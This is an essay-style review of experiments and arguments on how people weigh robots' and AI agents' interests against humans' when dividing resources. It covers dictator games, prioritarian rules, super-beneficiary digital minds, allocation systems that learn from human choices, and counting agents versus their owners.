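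In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom gave each of 151 children aged 5 to 10 four tokens for each of four recipients: a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. Children could give the tokens to the recipient or keep them to exchange for a prize. They gave significantly more to both the boy and the robot than to the rock, and they gave more to recipients they credited with more of a mind. However, they never had to choose between the boy and the robot, and neither was described as worse off. The researchers say it remains an open question what happens when protecting a robot conflicts with protecting a human.

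*Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from LMU Munich, describes an experiment in which adults said whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that was clearly a machine. People were less willing to sacrifice a robot after reading a story about its feelings, and many said they would sacrifice the injured people instead.

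This suggests that some people will put a robot first if they think it can feel. But the injured people were presumably worse off than the robot, so anyone who spared the robot wasn't giving priority to the worst off. They may have thought that harming someone is worse than failing to help, which is a common reason for refusing to sacrifice a human in such dilemmas.

In *Can Moral Rightness (Utilitarian Approach) Outweigh the Ingroup Favoritism Bias* (Chavez Gonzalez, Fraune and Wullenkord, 2022), people played an online game in teams of two humans and two robots. Afterwards, each participant chose someone to do an extra unpleasant task. In one condition the task was equally unpleasant for both teams, and in the other it was worse for the opposing team. Participants generally favoured their own team, but they picked their own team's robot for the task more often than they picked opponents.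 They may have thought the robot mattered less or that it wouldn't mind the task. These are the first two explanations in the table, and this experiment can't separate them either.

### How much will people give up to help the worse off?

When everyone involved is human, people differ widely in how they trade the total against the share of whoever has less. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes how James Andreoni and John Miller measured this in dictator games. They used a formula in which a dictator who keeps x and leaves the recipient with y values the result at

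U = (α · x^ρ + (1 − α) · y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on her own payoff, and ρ measures how willing she is to accept an unequal split for a larger total. If ρ is 1, she cares only about the weighted total. As ρ becomes very negative, she cares only about whichever party has less.

Andreoni and Miller sorted people into three types. We can use their estimates to calculate how much of $100 each type would give if the recipient gets exactly what the dictator gives up, and how much if the experimenter triples it.

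| Type | α | ρ | Gift without tripling | Gift with tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | $5 | $23 |
| Weakly Rawlsian | 0.654 | −0.350 | $38 | $32 |
| Weakly utilitarian | 0.576 | 0.669 | $28 | $78 |

The Rawlsian type gives less when gifts triple, because a gift of 32 dollars already leaves the recipient with 96. The utilitarian type gives far more, keeping 22 dollars while the recipient gets 235. The two types would therefore disagree most about how much to give a recipient that benefits unusually strongly from each dollar.

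Some people may care more about whether everyone has enough than about who has the least. Dohmen and co-authors ran five dictator-game experiments with 446 people in Germany and Georgia to separate concern for others' basic needs from maximin, generosity, envy and other motives. A substantial share of participants gave up income and accepted a smaller total to meet others' basic needs. Someone with this motive might help an AI that was about to lose its power supply but not one that simply had less than a person.

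Dictators' own money also affects what they give, which makes it harder to measure g. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking 300 people in the United Kingdom to choose between lives. The lives ranged from one with a well-paid job and a close family to one of illness, poverty and constant loneliness. Participants rated how satisfied someone would be with each life from 0 to 10, and chose between certain and uncertain outcomes for themselves and for society.

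Someone who prefers a life satisfaction of 6 for sure to an even chance of 4 or 8 has a curve that flattens as life satisfaction rises, like the square root. Most participants had such a curve. They were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, and their political views made no difference. Cooper and colleagues argue that governments therefore shouldn't judge policies by average life satisfaction. Their result fits prioritarianism, but people who simply dislike inequality could have made the same choices.

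*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) discusses another alternative to adding up wellbeing, the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's wellbeing together. This ranks options exactly as adding up the logarithms of everyone's wellbeing would, so it is also a prioritarian rule. The paper describes an earlier study in which researchers found it harder to push participants towards the answer with the largest total.

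### What French people think is fair to animals

The most developed survey method for a comparable question comes from research on animals. In *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, Espinosa and Treich (2025) asked eight questions of 1,526 French people, a sample representative by age and gender.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How much should an animal's suffering count, compared with an equal amount of human suffering? | 41.6% equally, 21.6% more, 29.9% less, 7.0% not for its own sake |
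| If it counts for its own sake, should people's distress about it count as well? | 82.8% yes |
| Should equal suffering in a cow and a chicken count equally? | 88.2% yes |
| Is it best to avoid conceiving an animal whose life would be very bad? | 77.4% yes |
| Is it better to bring into existence an animal whose life would be very good? | 81.3% yes |
| Should equal suffering in a captive and a wild animal count equally? | 79.6% yes, 16.4% said the captive animal's should count more |
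| Would the birth of a happy animal be desirable if it were slightly less happy than existing ones? | 49.9% yes, 42.7% neither desirable nor undesirable |
| Is it desirable to make the less happy animals happier and the happiest less happy, if total happiness rises a little? | 37.8% yes, 49.0% neither, 13.2% no |

Espinosa and Treich use a formula much like the one above, but they separate an animal's moral weight from its capacity for wellbeing. They score every animal's wellbeing on the same scale, say from 0 to 1, and multiply the score by the species' capacity before applying g. Capacity and moral weight can have the same effect on a choice. If g is the square root, cutting an animal's capacity to a quarter halves its contribution to the sum, and so does halving its moral weight.

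To get around this, the researchers asked about *equal amounts* of suffering. Someone who thinks chickens feel less than cows can still say the same amount of suffering should count equally in both. This wording would also work for questions about AIs, because it separates whether people think an AI can suffer from how much they think its suffering would matter.

The question would probably work less well for AIs, however, because many people won't accept the premise, as *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* found. Someone who can't believe that an AI suffers might answer that its suffering shouldn't count, even if she would give it full weight once convinced it was real. Some French respondents also seem not to have taken the question literally. More than a fifth said animal suffering should count *more* than an equal amount of human suffering, compared with 3.2% in an earlier Swedish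 survey. Espinosa and Treich find this implausible and suggest that respondents may have been expressing strong concern for animals or imagining that animals suffer more.

The question about inequality is a poor test of priority because the policy raises total happiness. Utilitarians should favour it too, so its low support can't be due to people caring about the total rather than giving priority to the worst off. People may have been reluctant to make any animal less happy, or found moving happiness between animals too strange. A better test for AIs would use a policy that lowers total happiness, which utilitarians would oppose but prioritarians could still support. Researchers would also need to compare an AI with a person, because Espinosa and Treich asked about inequality only among animals.

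Survey answers may also overstate what people would give up. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) points out that many people dislike factory farming and believe that farmed animals are sentient, but few stop buying animal products.

### Digital minds that gain more from less

The choice of moral rule would matter much more if some AIs could gain far more wellbeing than people from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that future conscious machines could do this. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary".

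They list nine ways this could come about. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, live on fewer resources than people and think thousands of times faster. They could feel pleasure more of the time, or feel more intense pleasure than any human can. They could have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, or stronger ones than ours. They could also achieve more of other things that may make life go well, such as knowledge and friendship. Lastly, the most efficient size for a mind may be much larger or smaller than a human brain. Whether several of these matter depends on what wellbeing is, but needing fewer resources would matter on almost any view. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

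Shulman and Bostrom say that if such minds already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once people were no longer useful. A prioritarian might reach a very different conclusion, depending on g. Suppose we divide 100 units of resources between one person and one digital mind, both starting with nothing. Each unit gives the person one unit of wellbeing and the digital mind 1,000.

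| Rule | Person's share of the resources |
|---|---|
| Largest total | 0% |
| Priority with the square root | 0.1% |
| Priority with the logarithm | 50% |
| Maximin | 99.9% |

With the square root, the best split gives the digital mind 1,000 times as many resources as the person. With the logarithm, the digital mind's efficiency only adds a constant to the sum, so it doesn't change the best split. Under maximin, the person gets nearly everything, because the digital mind needs very little to reach the same wellbeing. Giving the digital mind a lower moral weight may not change the split much. With the square root, halving its weight raises the person's share only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

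Copying digital minds causes a different problem. With the square root, one person at 100 adds 10 to the sum, and ten digital minds at 4 each add 20. If creating minds counts as a benefit, a prioritarian would prefer the ten digital minds, while a utilitarian would prefer the person, since 100 is more than 40. If views about animals carry over to digital minds, people may be divided on whether creating them is a benefit, since only half of the French respondents in the animal survey thought it desirable to add an animal slightly less happy than the others.

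Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might still get more than 90% of what they could want, because digital minds would make the world enormously richer. The harder part would be protecting the humans' share once digital minds outnumbered them. For example, a basic income paid equally to people and to digital minds that copy themselves rapidly would soon fall below what a person needs to live.

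More recent forecasts suggest that some of these routes are more likely than others. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 and asked them to assume that the first digital mind appears by 2040. The experts estimated what share of digital minds' total welfare would belong, ten years later, to individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was 0%. But the median forecasts implied that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. These experts therefore seem to consider large numbers of digital minds more likely than a few with enormous capacities for welfare, though the survey probably attracted people who take digital minds unusually seriously.

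### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could find out why people put a person before a worse-off AI by giving them several related choices. Participants would be onlookers with nothing to gain, and the instructions would say that no human benefits from what the AI receives. In each choice, participants would give either one unit of wellbeing to one party or a larger amount to another, and the researchers would increase the larger amount until the participant chose it.

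The table shows what we should expect from three people. The first uses the square root but gives AIs a weight of 0.4. The second also uses the square root but is sure that AIs have no wellbeing. The third gives no priority to the worse off and gives AIs a weight of 0.9.

| Choice | AIs matter less | AIs have no wellbeing | No priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for a person at 100 that match 1 unit for a person at 25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
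| Units for an AI at 100 that match 1 unit for an AI at 25 | 2 | No preference | 1 |
| Units for an AI at 25 that match 1 unit for a person at 25 | 2.5 | No amount is enough | 1.1 |
| Effect of evidence that AIs have wellbeing on the choice between a person at 100 and an AI at 25 | None | Switches to the AI | None |

The choice between two people measures g without involving AIs. In the choice between two AIs, their moral weight cancels out, so a participant who thinks AIs matter little should still favour the worse-off one. That choice also shows whether people give priority only to worse-off humans. When the person and the AI are equally badly off, g cancels out and the answer reflects how much the participant thinks the AI counts.

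The first three choices can't distinguish giving AIs a low moral weight from doubting that they have wellbeing. Someone who gives AIs full weight but sees only a 40% chance that they have wellbeing should answer exactly like someone who gives them a weight of 0.4. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to change how likely participants think it is that the AI has wellbeing. *Perception of Experience Influences Altruism and Perception of Agency Influences Trust*, by Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, provides a model for this, since it varied how capable of feeling a bot seemed in a dictator game. But describing an AI's feelings may also make it more likeable, so another group should read an equally charming description of an AI that doesn't feel. Participants should also estimate the chance that the AI has wellbeing before and after reading.

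The experiment would need an object as a control, because people divided losses differently from gains even when the other party was a rock. If participants favoured a thermostat with a low score over one with a high score, they would probably be responding to the scores rather than thinking about anyone's wellbeing.

Researchers should also repeat the choices with smaller and larger numbers. With the square root, multiplying everyone's wellbeing by the same amount never changes which option is better. People may not be so consistent. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which develops rules for triage and similar decisions, allows aversion to inequality to rise or fall with the amounts at stake. A participant might favour the worse-off party at 25 and 100 but not at 2.5 and 10. A researcher who used one pair for people and the other for AIs could mistake that for a difference in how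 the participant treats people and AIs.

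## What would an allocation system learn from these choices?

An allocation system is an AI system that divides money, computing power, service time or other goods among several parties. If it inferred from people's choices how much an AI agent's share should count, it could conclude that the share counts almost as much as a person's or not at all, depending on which choices it saw. People also choose differently when they know that an AI will learn from their choices.

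### From choices to a weight

To infer values from choices, designers first assume a formula for what people care about. A simple one is

U = (1 − w) · x + w · y

Here x is the chooser's own payoff, y is the AI's, and w is the weight she puts on the AI's payoff. If w is 0, she cares only about her own payoff. If w is 0.5, a dollar for the AI is worth as much to her as a dollar of her own. When she has more than the AI, w equals *b* in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, which measures her guilt about having more.

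People don't always pick the option they value most, so the designers also need a formula for how likely each choice is. For two options A and B, the usual one is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (U_A − U_B)))

where e is about 2.718 and s measures how consistent people are. If s is 0, they choose at random. If it is very large, they nearly always choose the option with the higher U. The system then tries many values of w and s, works out how probable each pair makes the whole set of observed choices, and keeps the pair that makes them most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

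In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, 34% of American trustees shared with an AI and 75% shared with a person. Trustees chose between 70 points for each player and 100 for themselves, so a trustee who gave the other player a weight of 0.3 would be equally likely to choose either. If we set the sensitivity s at 0.05 per point, the fitted weights are 0.17 for the AI and 0.52 for the person, so the AI counts about a third as much. If we set s at 0.1, the weights are 0.23 and 0.41, and the AI counts more than half as much. Both values of s fit the data perfectly because a single kind of choice can't determine both s and the weights.

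Researchers therefore need choices in which generosity costs different amounts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had each dictator choose one option from each of 30 pairs. They then fitted a formula like this one, with separate weights for when the dictator was ahead and behind.

A system can also imitate people's choices without using the formula. In the same experiment, an algorithm predicted each dictator's next choice from patterns in their earlier ones, without estimating any weight. Trained on 24 of a dictator's choices and tested on the other six, it was right 82% of the time, compared with about 67% for always guessing that dictators would take the option that paid them more. But an algorithm can predict choices well without distinguishing the reasons for them, and this matters when it has to divide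 things in a new situation.

### The same AI, many different weights

Dividing what people give an AI by what they give a person is a quick method, but the ratio could be almost anything, depending on which results from earlier sections are used.

| Choice | AI | Person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offers out of 100 (Fu and colleagues) | 38.2 | 41.7 | 0.92 |
| First offers out of 12, by players labelled human (Godazgar and colleagues) | 2.50 | 3.02 | 0.83 |
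| Weight on a partner's payoff, if a machine earns for another participant (von Schenk and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| American trustees who shared (Karpus and colleagues) | 34% | 75% | 0.45 |
| Imaginary gifts out of 100 yuan (Chen and colleagues, third experiment) | 1.9 | 34.7 | 0.05 |
| Weight on a partner's payoff, if nobody gets the machine's earnings (von Schenk and colleagues) | About 0 | 0.35 | About 0 |

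Proposers' offers may reflect fear of refusal as well as concern for the opponent, so the ratio of 0.92 doesn't mean that an AI matters 92% as much as a person. A proposer who cared about neither the person nor the AI would produce the same ratio if she expected people to refuse anything below 41.7 points and GPT-5.4 to refuse anything below 38.2. Subtracting the 16 points that a selfish player would offer an equally selfish opponent lowers the ratio to 0.86. This doesn't remove the effect of fear of refusal, because proposers probably expected opponents to turn down offers well above 16.

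The ratio can also change during a game. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, players labelled as human offered more to supposed humans than to supposed AIs, and this difference grew by about 0.05 points per round. A system trained on late rounds would give AIs less weight than a system trained on early rounds would.

Recipients in dictator games can't refuse gifts, and the gifts suggest much lower weights, but they aren't proportional to weights either. If giving a dollar costs a dollar, people with weights of 0.45 and 0.05 should both give nothing. *Human versus robot recipients in dictator games* argues against treating gifts to non-human recipients as a graded measure of concern. If most people give a robot nothing and a few give it half, a single weight fitted to all of them may not describe any of them.

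Choices in which the chooser gives up nothing have the opposite problem, because anyone who gives the AI's gain any positive weight will choose the same option. Zhuang and colleagues' participants treated humans and AIs alike when they had nothing to lose, but they could have done so even if they cared much less about the AIs than about the humans.

The formula may also assume the wrong motive for giving. Niszczota and Antoniou describe dictators as feeling psychological discomfort when they depart from the norm of an equal split. How much they feel depends on how far they depart from it and how strongly they tend to follow rules, so a dictator could give an AI half of 10 dollars without caring whether it gets anything. We could tell the two motives apart by letting dictators skip the decision and keep the 10 dollars. Those who value the AI's payoff should still want to give, while those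 who only dislike breaking a rule might happily leave with the money.

The closest evidence comes from Dev and colleagues, who asked some students whether they wanted to give a robot anything before asking how much. The odds of a gift were 98% lower among these students. Average gifts differed by 0.75 standard deviations between the two wordings, compared with 0.44 between imaginary and real money. The researchers compared separate studies without randomly assigning students to them, but the difference is still very large for a small change in wording. If gifts mainly reflected how much students cared about the robot's payoff, the wording shouldn't have mattered so much.

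### What a system would have to record

A fitted weight can combine several things that a system needs to keep apart. We could write the value of a unit given to an AI, compared with a unit given to a person, as

r = p · u · m + h

where p is the chance that the AI has wellbeing, u is how useful the good is to it compared with a person, m is how much its wellbeing matters, and h is concern for any human beneficiary.

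Suppose Ana and Ben both have an r of 0.1 for money when no human benefits from giving it to the AI. Ana is sure that the AI has wellbeing and can use money as well as a person can, but thinks its wellbeing matters a tenth as much as a person's. Ben thinks its wellbeing would matter as much as a person's, but sees only a 20% chance that it has any and thinks money is half as useful to it. They make the same choices about money today. If the good were instead electricity, which we assume is as useful to the AI as to a person, Ana's r would stay at 0.1 and Ben's would rise to 0.2. If they then saw proof that the AI had wellbeing, Ben's would rise to 1. A system that stored only the 0.1 would be wrong about Ben in both cases.

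The usefulness of the good matters, since onlookers in Potinteu and colleagues' study favoured sharing electricity with a robot over sharing money with it. A system that learned only from gifts of money might give AI agents too little computing power.

A system that ignores who benefits from an AI agent's earnings can make errors in both directions. Suppose it pooled equal numbers of von Schenk and colleagues' choices in which another participant received the agent's earnings and choices in which no one did. It might settle on a weight of 0.12, halfway between 0.24 for the first group and zero for the second. It would then give too much to agents whose earnings help no one and too little to the people who benefit from the other agents.

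The system also needs data on what each chooser gave up by her choice, including what she expected to lose if the other side refused or retaliated. Participants in the same experiment favoured themselves even when their partner was human. Designers presumably don't want an allocation system to copy this preference, because the system divides goods among others and receives no share itself. They need to know how people weigh an AI against another person, rather than against themselves.

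### Teaching an AI to be fair

Even a complete record would be misleading if people behaved differently because a system was learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people do this with 213 participants who played the ultimatum game as responders. Each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half supposedly from people. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

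People who thought they were training an AI refused offers of 1 to 3 dollars more often than the others did, but accepted offers of 4 to 6 dollars about as often. They may have been investing in better offers for themselves, because the later session paid three times the bonus for the same winnings. So in a second experiment with 335 people, the researchers told one group that only other participants would face the AI. This group refused low offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves, and more often than people who weren't training one.

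Participants gave up very little by refusing money. They received 5% of what they won in one randomly chosen round, so refusing 3 dollars cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise, or about 0.6 cents on average. People might be less willing to teach fairness if it cost them several dollars.

The same team reported five more experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a news report from the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the change in behaviour persisted after the training ended. So designers can't assume people will return to their usual choices once a system stops learning from them.

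### Ignoring the effect on later participants

Klockmann and colleagues found much less concern for the people an algorithm would affect. Their 161 dictators, mostly students in Frankfurt, divided points with another participant 30 times. An algorithm then learned from each dictator's choices and made a 31st decision on the dictator's behalf. That decision counted as much towards their pay as one earlier choice picked at random.

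The researchers varied the other consequences of the training. The middle column of the table covers only choices in which one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver.

| What the algorithm's decisions affected | Selfish choices | Weight on the receiver when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The current pair | 66.0% | 0.40 |
| The current pair and a later pair | 68.3% | 0.34 |
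| Both pairs, with each current player also earning half of what their successor got | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| The same, but the current players might swap successors | 48.4% | 0.51 |
| The current pair, who might swap the payoffs the algorithm chose | 58.2% | 0.49 |

Telling dictators that their choices would also affect a later pair made no clear difference to how selfish they were. They became much less selfish only when they themselves might receive what the algorithm gave the later receiver.

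Self-interest explains some of that change. A wholly selfish dictator who might swap successors should act as if she put a weight of 0.10 on the receiver, since she might end up with part of the receiver's money. But compared with dictators whose successors were fixed, the weight rose by 0.16 when they were ahead and by 0.29 when they were behind. Klockmann and colleagues compare this to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose more fairly because they don't know which position they will occupy. They also mention that anxious dictators may have overestimated the risk of a swap. Either way, a system without data on the swap would treat the dictators' efforts to protect themselves from bad luck as concern for others.

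Each group had only 30 to 34 dictators. After correcting for the number of tests, the difference between fixed and uncertain successors is still significant, but most of the differences between the last two rows of the table are not.

The results seem to contradict those of Treiman and colleagues, whose participants gave up money to train an AI that only other people would face. One likely reason is that generosity cost more in Frankfurt, where participants earned about 13 euros on average. Another is that every dictator there knew an algorithm was learning from their choices. The experiment therefore shows that mentioning later participants adds little, but it can't show whether training an algorithm makes people fairer.

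### Are these choices better evidence of values?

People might think harder about choices they know will train an AI, which would make those choices better evidence. The dictators who might swap successors took 13.9 seconds per choice, compared with 9.9 seconds for those with fixed successors. But the slower group also had a more complicated problem to solve, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean they thought more about fairness.

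Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, looked for deliberation more directly in three experiments. This time the AI would learn how to *respond* to offers that participants would make in a later session. To earn the most money, participants should have accepted low offers, which would pay them now and teach the AI to accept their own low offers later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. That conclusion seems too strong, because someone could decide after careful thought that she doesn't want an AI to accept unfair offers, even if she could profit from it.

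There is better evidence that some of the fairness is for show or out of habit. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the first study, describes a version in which participants learned that nobody would face the AI they had trained. They still refused low offers about as often as other trainers, even though teaching that AI to be fair would help no one. Perhaps the webcam picture made them feel watched, or they didn't believe the instructions.

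People with strong views also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a system averages the weights two people give an AI. One chooses as if her weight were 0.3, and the other thinks the right weight is 0.1. If he chooses honestly, the system will use 0.2. If he chooses as if his weight were 0, it will use 0.15, which is closer to his 0.1. With millions of people, each would have less influence and so less to gain from exaggerating, but organized groups could still shift the average.

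These choices are worse than ordinary ones for estimating the weight w that a person puts on an AI's payoff, unless the formula includes the wish to teach. Suppose a responder refuses an AI's offer of 2 dollars out of 10. The formula values accepting at 2 · (1 − w) + 8w, or 2 + 6w, and refusing at 0, so the system would infer that w is below minus one third. It would conclude that she wants the AI to do badly and would give up money to ensure it, when she may only have wanted the AI to make fairer offers. An allocation system that learned from many such refusals could end up withholding resources from AI agents because people had tried to teach them to be fair.

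The same choices are more useful as evidence of how people want an AI to behave, but only if people know how it will learn. In their 2023 study, Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. An AI that learns to maximize its own earnings would respond to a refusal by offering more next time, while one that copies people would learn to refuse low offers itself. Participants who expected their refusals to raise the AI's future offers may not have wanted to teach it to refuse low offers.

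## How should people be asked, and whose answers should count?

If AI agents only act for their users, an allocation system should count the users, not the agents. Surveys about AI recipients should ask separately whether an AI can benefit from a share and how much that benefit matters, because a single answer can't distinguish the two judgments. Researchers disagree about whether a system should follow the judgments of people who think AIs count for little.

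Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that designers who want an AI to follow society's values must decide whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement) and how to combine them into one rule (aggregation). Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because it can't work out what society wants until they are made. A vote can't settle them either, because someone must first decide who votes. Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

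### Counting people or counting agents

Designers of an allocation system decide whose views shape its rule and who counts as a party when it divides something. Agents that are easy to copy make both decisions harder.

Suppose a system divides 100 units of computing time among ten people and 90 AI agents. One person owns 81 of the agents, and the other nine own one each.

| Rule | Units for the owner of 81 agents and her agents | Units for each other person and their agent |
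|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every person and agent | 82 | 2 |
| An agent's share is a tenth of a person's | 47.9 | 5.8 |
| Equal shares for every person, none for agents | 10 | 10 |

Giving agents smaller shares doesn't solve the problem. Even if a system learned from people's choices to count an agent as a tenth of a person, the owner's side would get nearly half the units, and she could get more by copying her agents.

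She could gain an advantage with far fewer than 81 agents. Suppose all ten people started with one agent each, and every person and agent got an equal share. Each person and their agent would together get 10 units. If she then made one copy of her agent, her side would get 14.3 units and every other side would get 9.5. The others would then have a reason to copy their agents too. If they all made the same number of copies, each side would get 10 units again, but they would have wasted some computing power on the copies.

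The same could happen in a survey. If every agent could answer, the owner's side would cast 82 of the 100 votes. Baum warns that copied AIs with an equal say could outvote everyone else, and *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) adds that someone could do this deliberately, just by copying software onto new hardware.

A headcount of AI agents can be misleading. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed to have 1.5 million of them. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each, Fortune (2026) reports. Wiz's Gal Nagli said anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop command, according to CTech. The site also had no way to distinguish an AI from a person running a script, so its figure wasn't a reliable count of AIs either.

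### Agents for users and agents with interests

Counting people works well for agents that only act for their users, because any share such an agent gets belongs to its user. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, notes that web browsers are also called "user agents" because they act on our behalf. Nobody thinks opening a second browser entitles a customer to a second share, and running a second AI agent shouldn't either.

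An agent with interests of its own would be different, because each copy could itself do well or badly. Dividing everything among the ten people would then ignore 90 of the 100 parties. Baum says that excluding AIs merely because they would outvote humans would be like apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

One compromise is to make copies split the share of the agent they came from. In the example, the ten people and ten original agents would each be allotted 5 units, and the owner's 81 agents would split one of those shares, so she would gain nothing by copying. But each of her agents would get only about 0.06 units, although none of them chose to be copied. If agents needed computing time to keep running, that share could be far too small, much as Shulman and Bostrom feared that an equal basic income would become too small for humans.

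### Rules that companies have adopted

Companies have begun to write rules about serving AI agents, and these rules treat the agents as tools. In November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that United's terms require written permission for AI agents but let search engines index its public pages. Such a ban would stop someone with a thousand agents from taking all the cheap seats, but it also blocks someone who wants a single agent to buy one ticket.

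World, an identity network co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offers an alternative called AgentKit, which lets an agent prove that a unique person is behind it, according to Unchained. An engineer at the World Foundation told DL News that platforms can then allocate access "strictly on a per-human basis", even when agents carry out the transactions. This corresponds to the last rule in the table. However, World is promoting its own product, and people need a verified World ID to use it. A platform that relied on AgentKit alone would no longer favor people with many agents, but it would favor people with a World ID.

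### Paying people to predict the common view

People can easily sound generous in a survey without giving up any money. In 2013 the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a method that uses a bonus to counter this. Participants read a list of possible actions, such as every way to divide 10 pounds, and rate each from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers pick one action at random and pay the bonus to participants whose rating of it matches the most common rating. To earn it, a participant should report what she thinks most people would say, even if another answer would make her look kinder.

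Niszczota and Antoniou used this method in their study of language models that divide money. In the British experiment, participants received 75 pence and could earn a 50 pence bonus.

The instructions in that experiment were unclear about who would get the money. Participants read that a person had delegated the task to a language model, but also that the model would receive 10 pounds and could keep whatever it didn't give away. The options listed what "LLM A" would get. Some participants may have concluded that the model would keep the money for itself. This could explain why nearly twice as many participants gave their highest rating to handing over all 10 pounds when a model made the split, since an AI with no use for money might as well give it all away. Participants may also have rated the model's selfish splits lower than a person's because they think an AI shouldn't keep money, and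 not just because they dislike AIs making such decisions.

To adapt the method to AI recipients, researchers could have a person divide the money in every version and vary only the recipient. One group would rate splits with another person, a second with an AI agent that passes its money to a named person, a third with one that passes its money to no one, and a fourth with a rock. If the third group rated keeping everything as less appropriate than the fourth group did, the norm would seem to require something for an AI that it doesn't require for an object.

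The method can hide disagreement, however, because it measures what people expect others to say. Suppose 60% of people think it is fine to give an AI nothing, 40% think it is very wrong, and everyone knows this. To earn the bonus, everyone should answer that it is fine, so the results would look unanimous. People may also have little idea what others think about AI recipients. They might choose the equal split because it is the most obvious guess, even if few of them believe in it.

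Niszczota and Antoniou's participants may also have been unsure which question to answer, because they were asked for their own opinions but promised payment for matching everyone else's. It would be clearer to ask people for their own view first, without a bonus, and then pay them for predicting the most common answer.

### How settled are people's views?

Even sincere answers are a weak basis for a rule if a short conversation can change them. In an online experiment, researchers asked 400 Americans how bad it would be to harm a chimpanzee or a "digital human", compared with harming an ordinary person. They described digital humans as exact computer simulations of people, with the same capacity to suffer.

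Each participant then had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued to half of them that harming a chimpanzee is as wrong as harming a person, and to the other half that harming a digital human is. The table shows participants' ratings of the being they discussed. A rating of 100 means the same as for an ordinary person.

| Average rating from 0 to 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How bad it is to harm a digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 |
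| A digital human's capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| How bad it is to harm a chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| A chimpanzee's capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Concern for digital humans rose by 12.5 points and concern for chimpanzees by 3.7, but concern for chimpanzees was already high and so had less room to rise.

Before the conversation, participants rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at only 54 out of 100, even though they had just read that digital humans can suffer exactly as much as people. Researchers who ask people to "suppose" an AI can feel therefore can't assume that they will. When participants rated a being's capacity to suffer ten points higher, they also rated harming it about 6.5 points worse, while ten extra points for intelligence went with only about one. This suggests that participants saw harming digital humans as less bad than harming people in large part because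 they doubted that digital humans can feel.

The experiment shows that people's answers can change quickly, but not that the change lasts. Participants gave their second ratings in the same session, after seeing their first ratings and reading an instruction to change them if their views had changed. Some may have raised their ratings because they could tell what the researchers expected. The researchers planned to ask again about a month later.

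GPT-4o also argued for only one side. If it could lower the ratings just as much by arguing the opposite, people's answers would depend on which argument they heard last. A company that profits when agents get more resources would then have a reason to offer the public such conversations.

Study designers can't throw out every answer that someone has influenced. Baum (2024) points out that teaching ethics also changes people's values, and most of us think that is good. A fairer test would be to give participants the best arguments on both sides, then treat their answers as settled if those answers are the same a month later.

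### Averages and the people most affected

The simplest way to combine answers is to average them, but the average may be far from what the most affected people want. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) studied this by asking 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether a public servant or an AI should decide on applications for welfare benefits, when the AI would be faster but would wrongly reject more people.

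In the first study, 987 Americans accepted, on average, an extra 2.4 percentage points of wrongful rejections for each week saved. But participants who were claiming benefits were less willing than the others to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Claimants were about a fifth of the sample, so the overall average willingness was about 1 point below the non-claimants' average and nearly 5 points above the claimants'.

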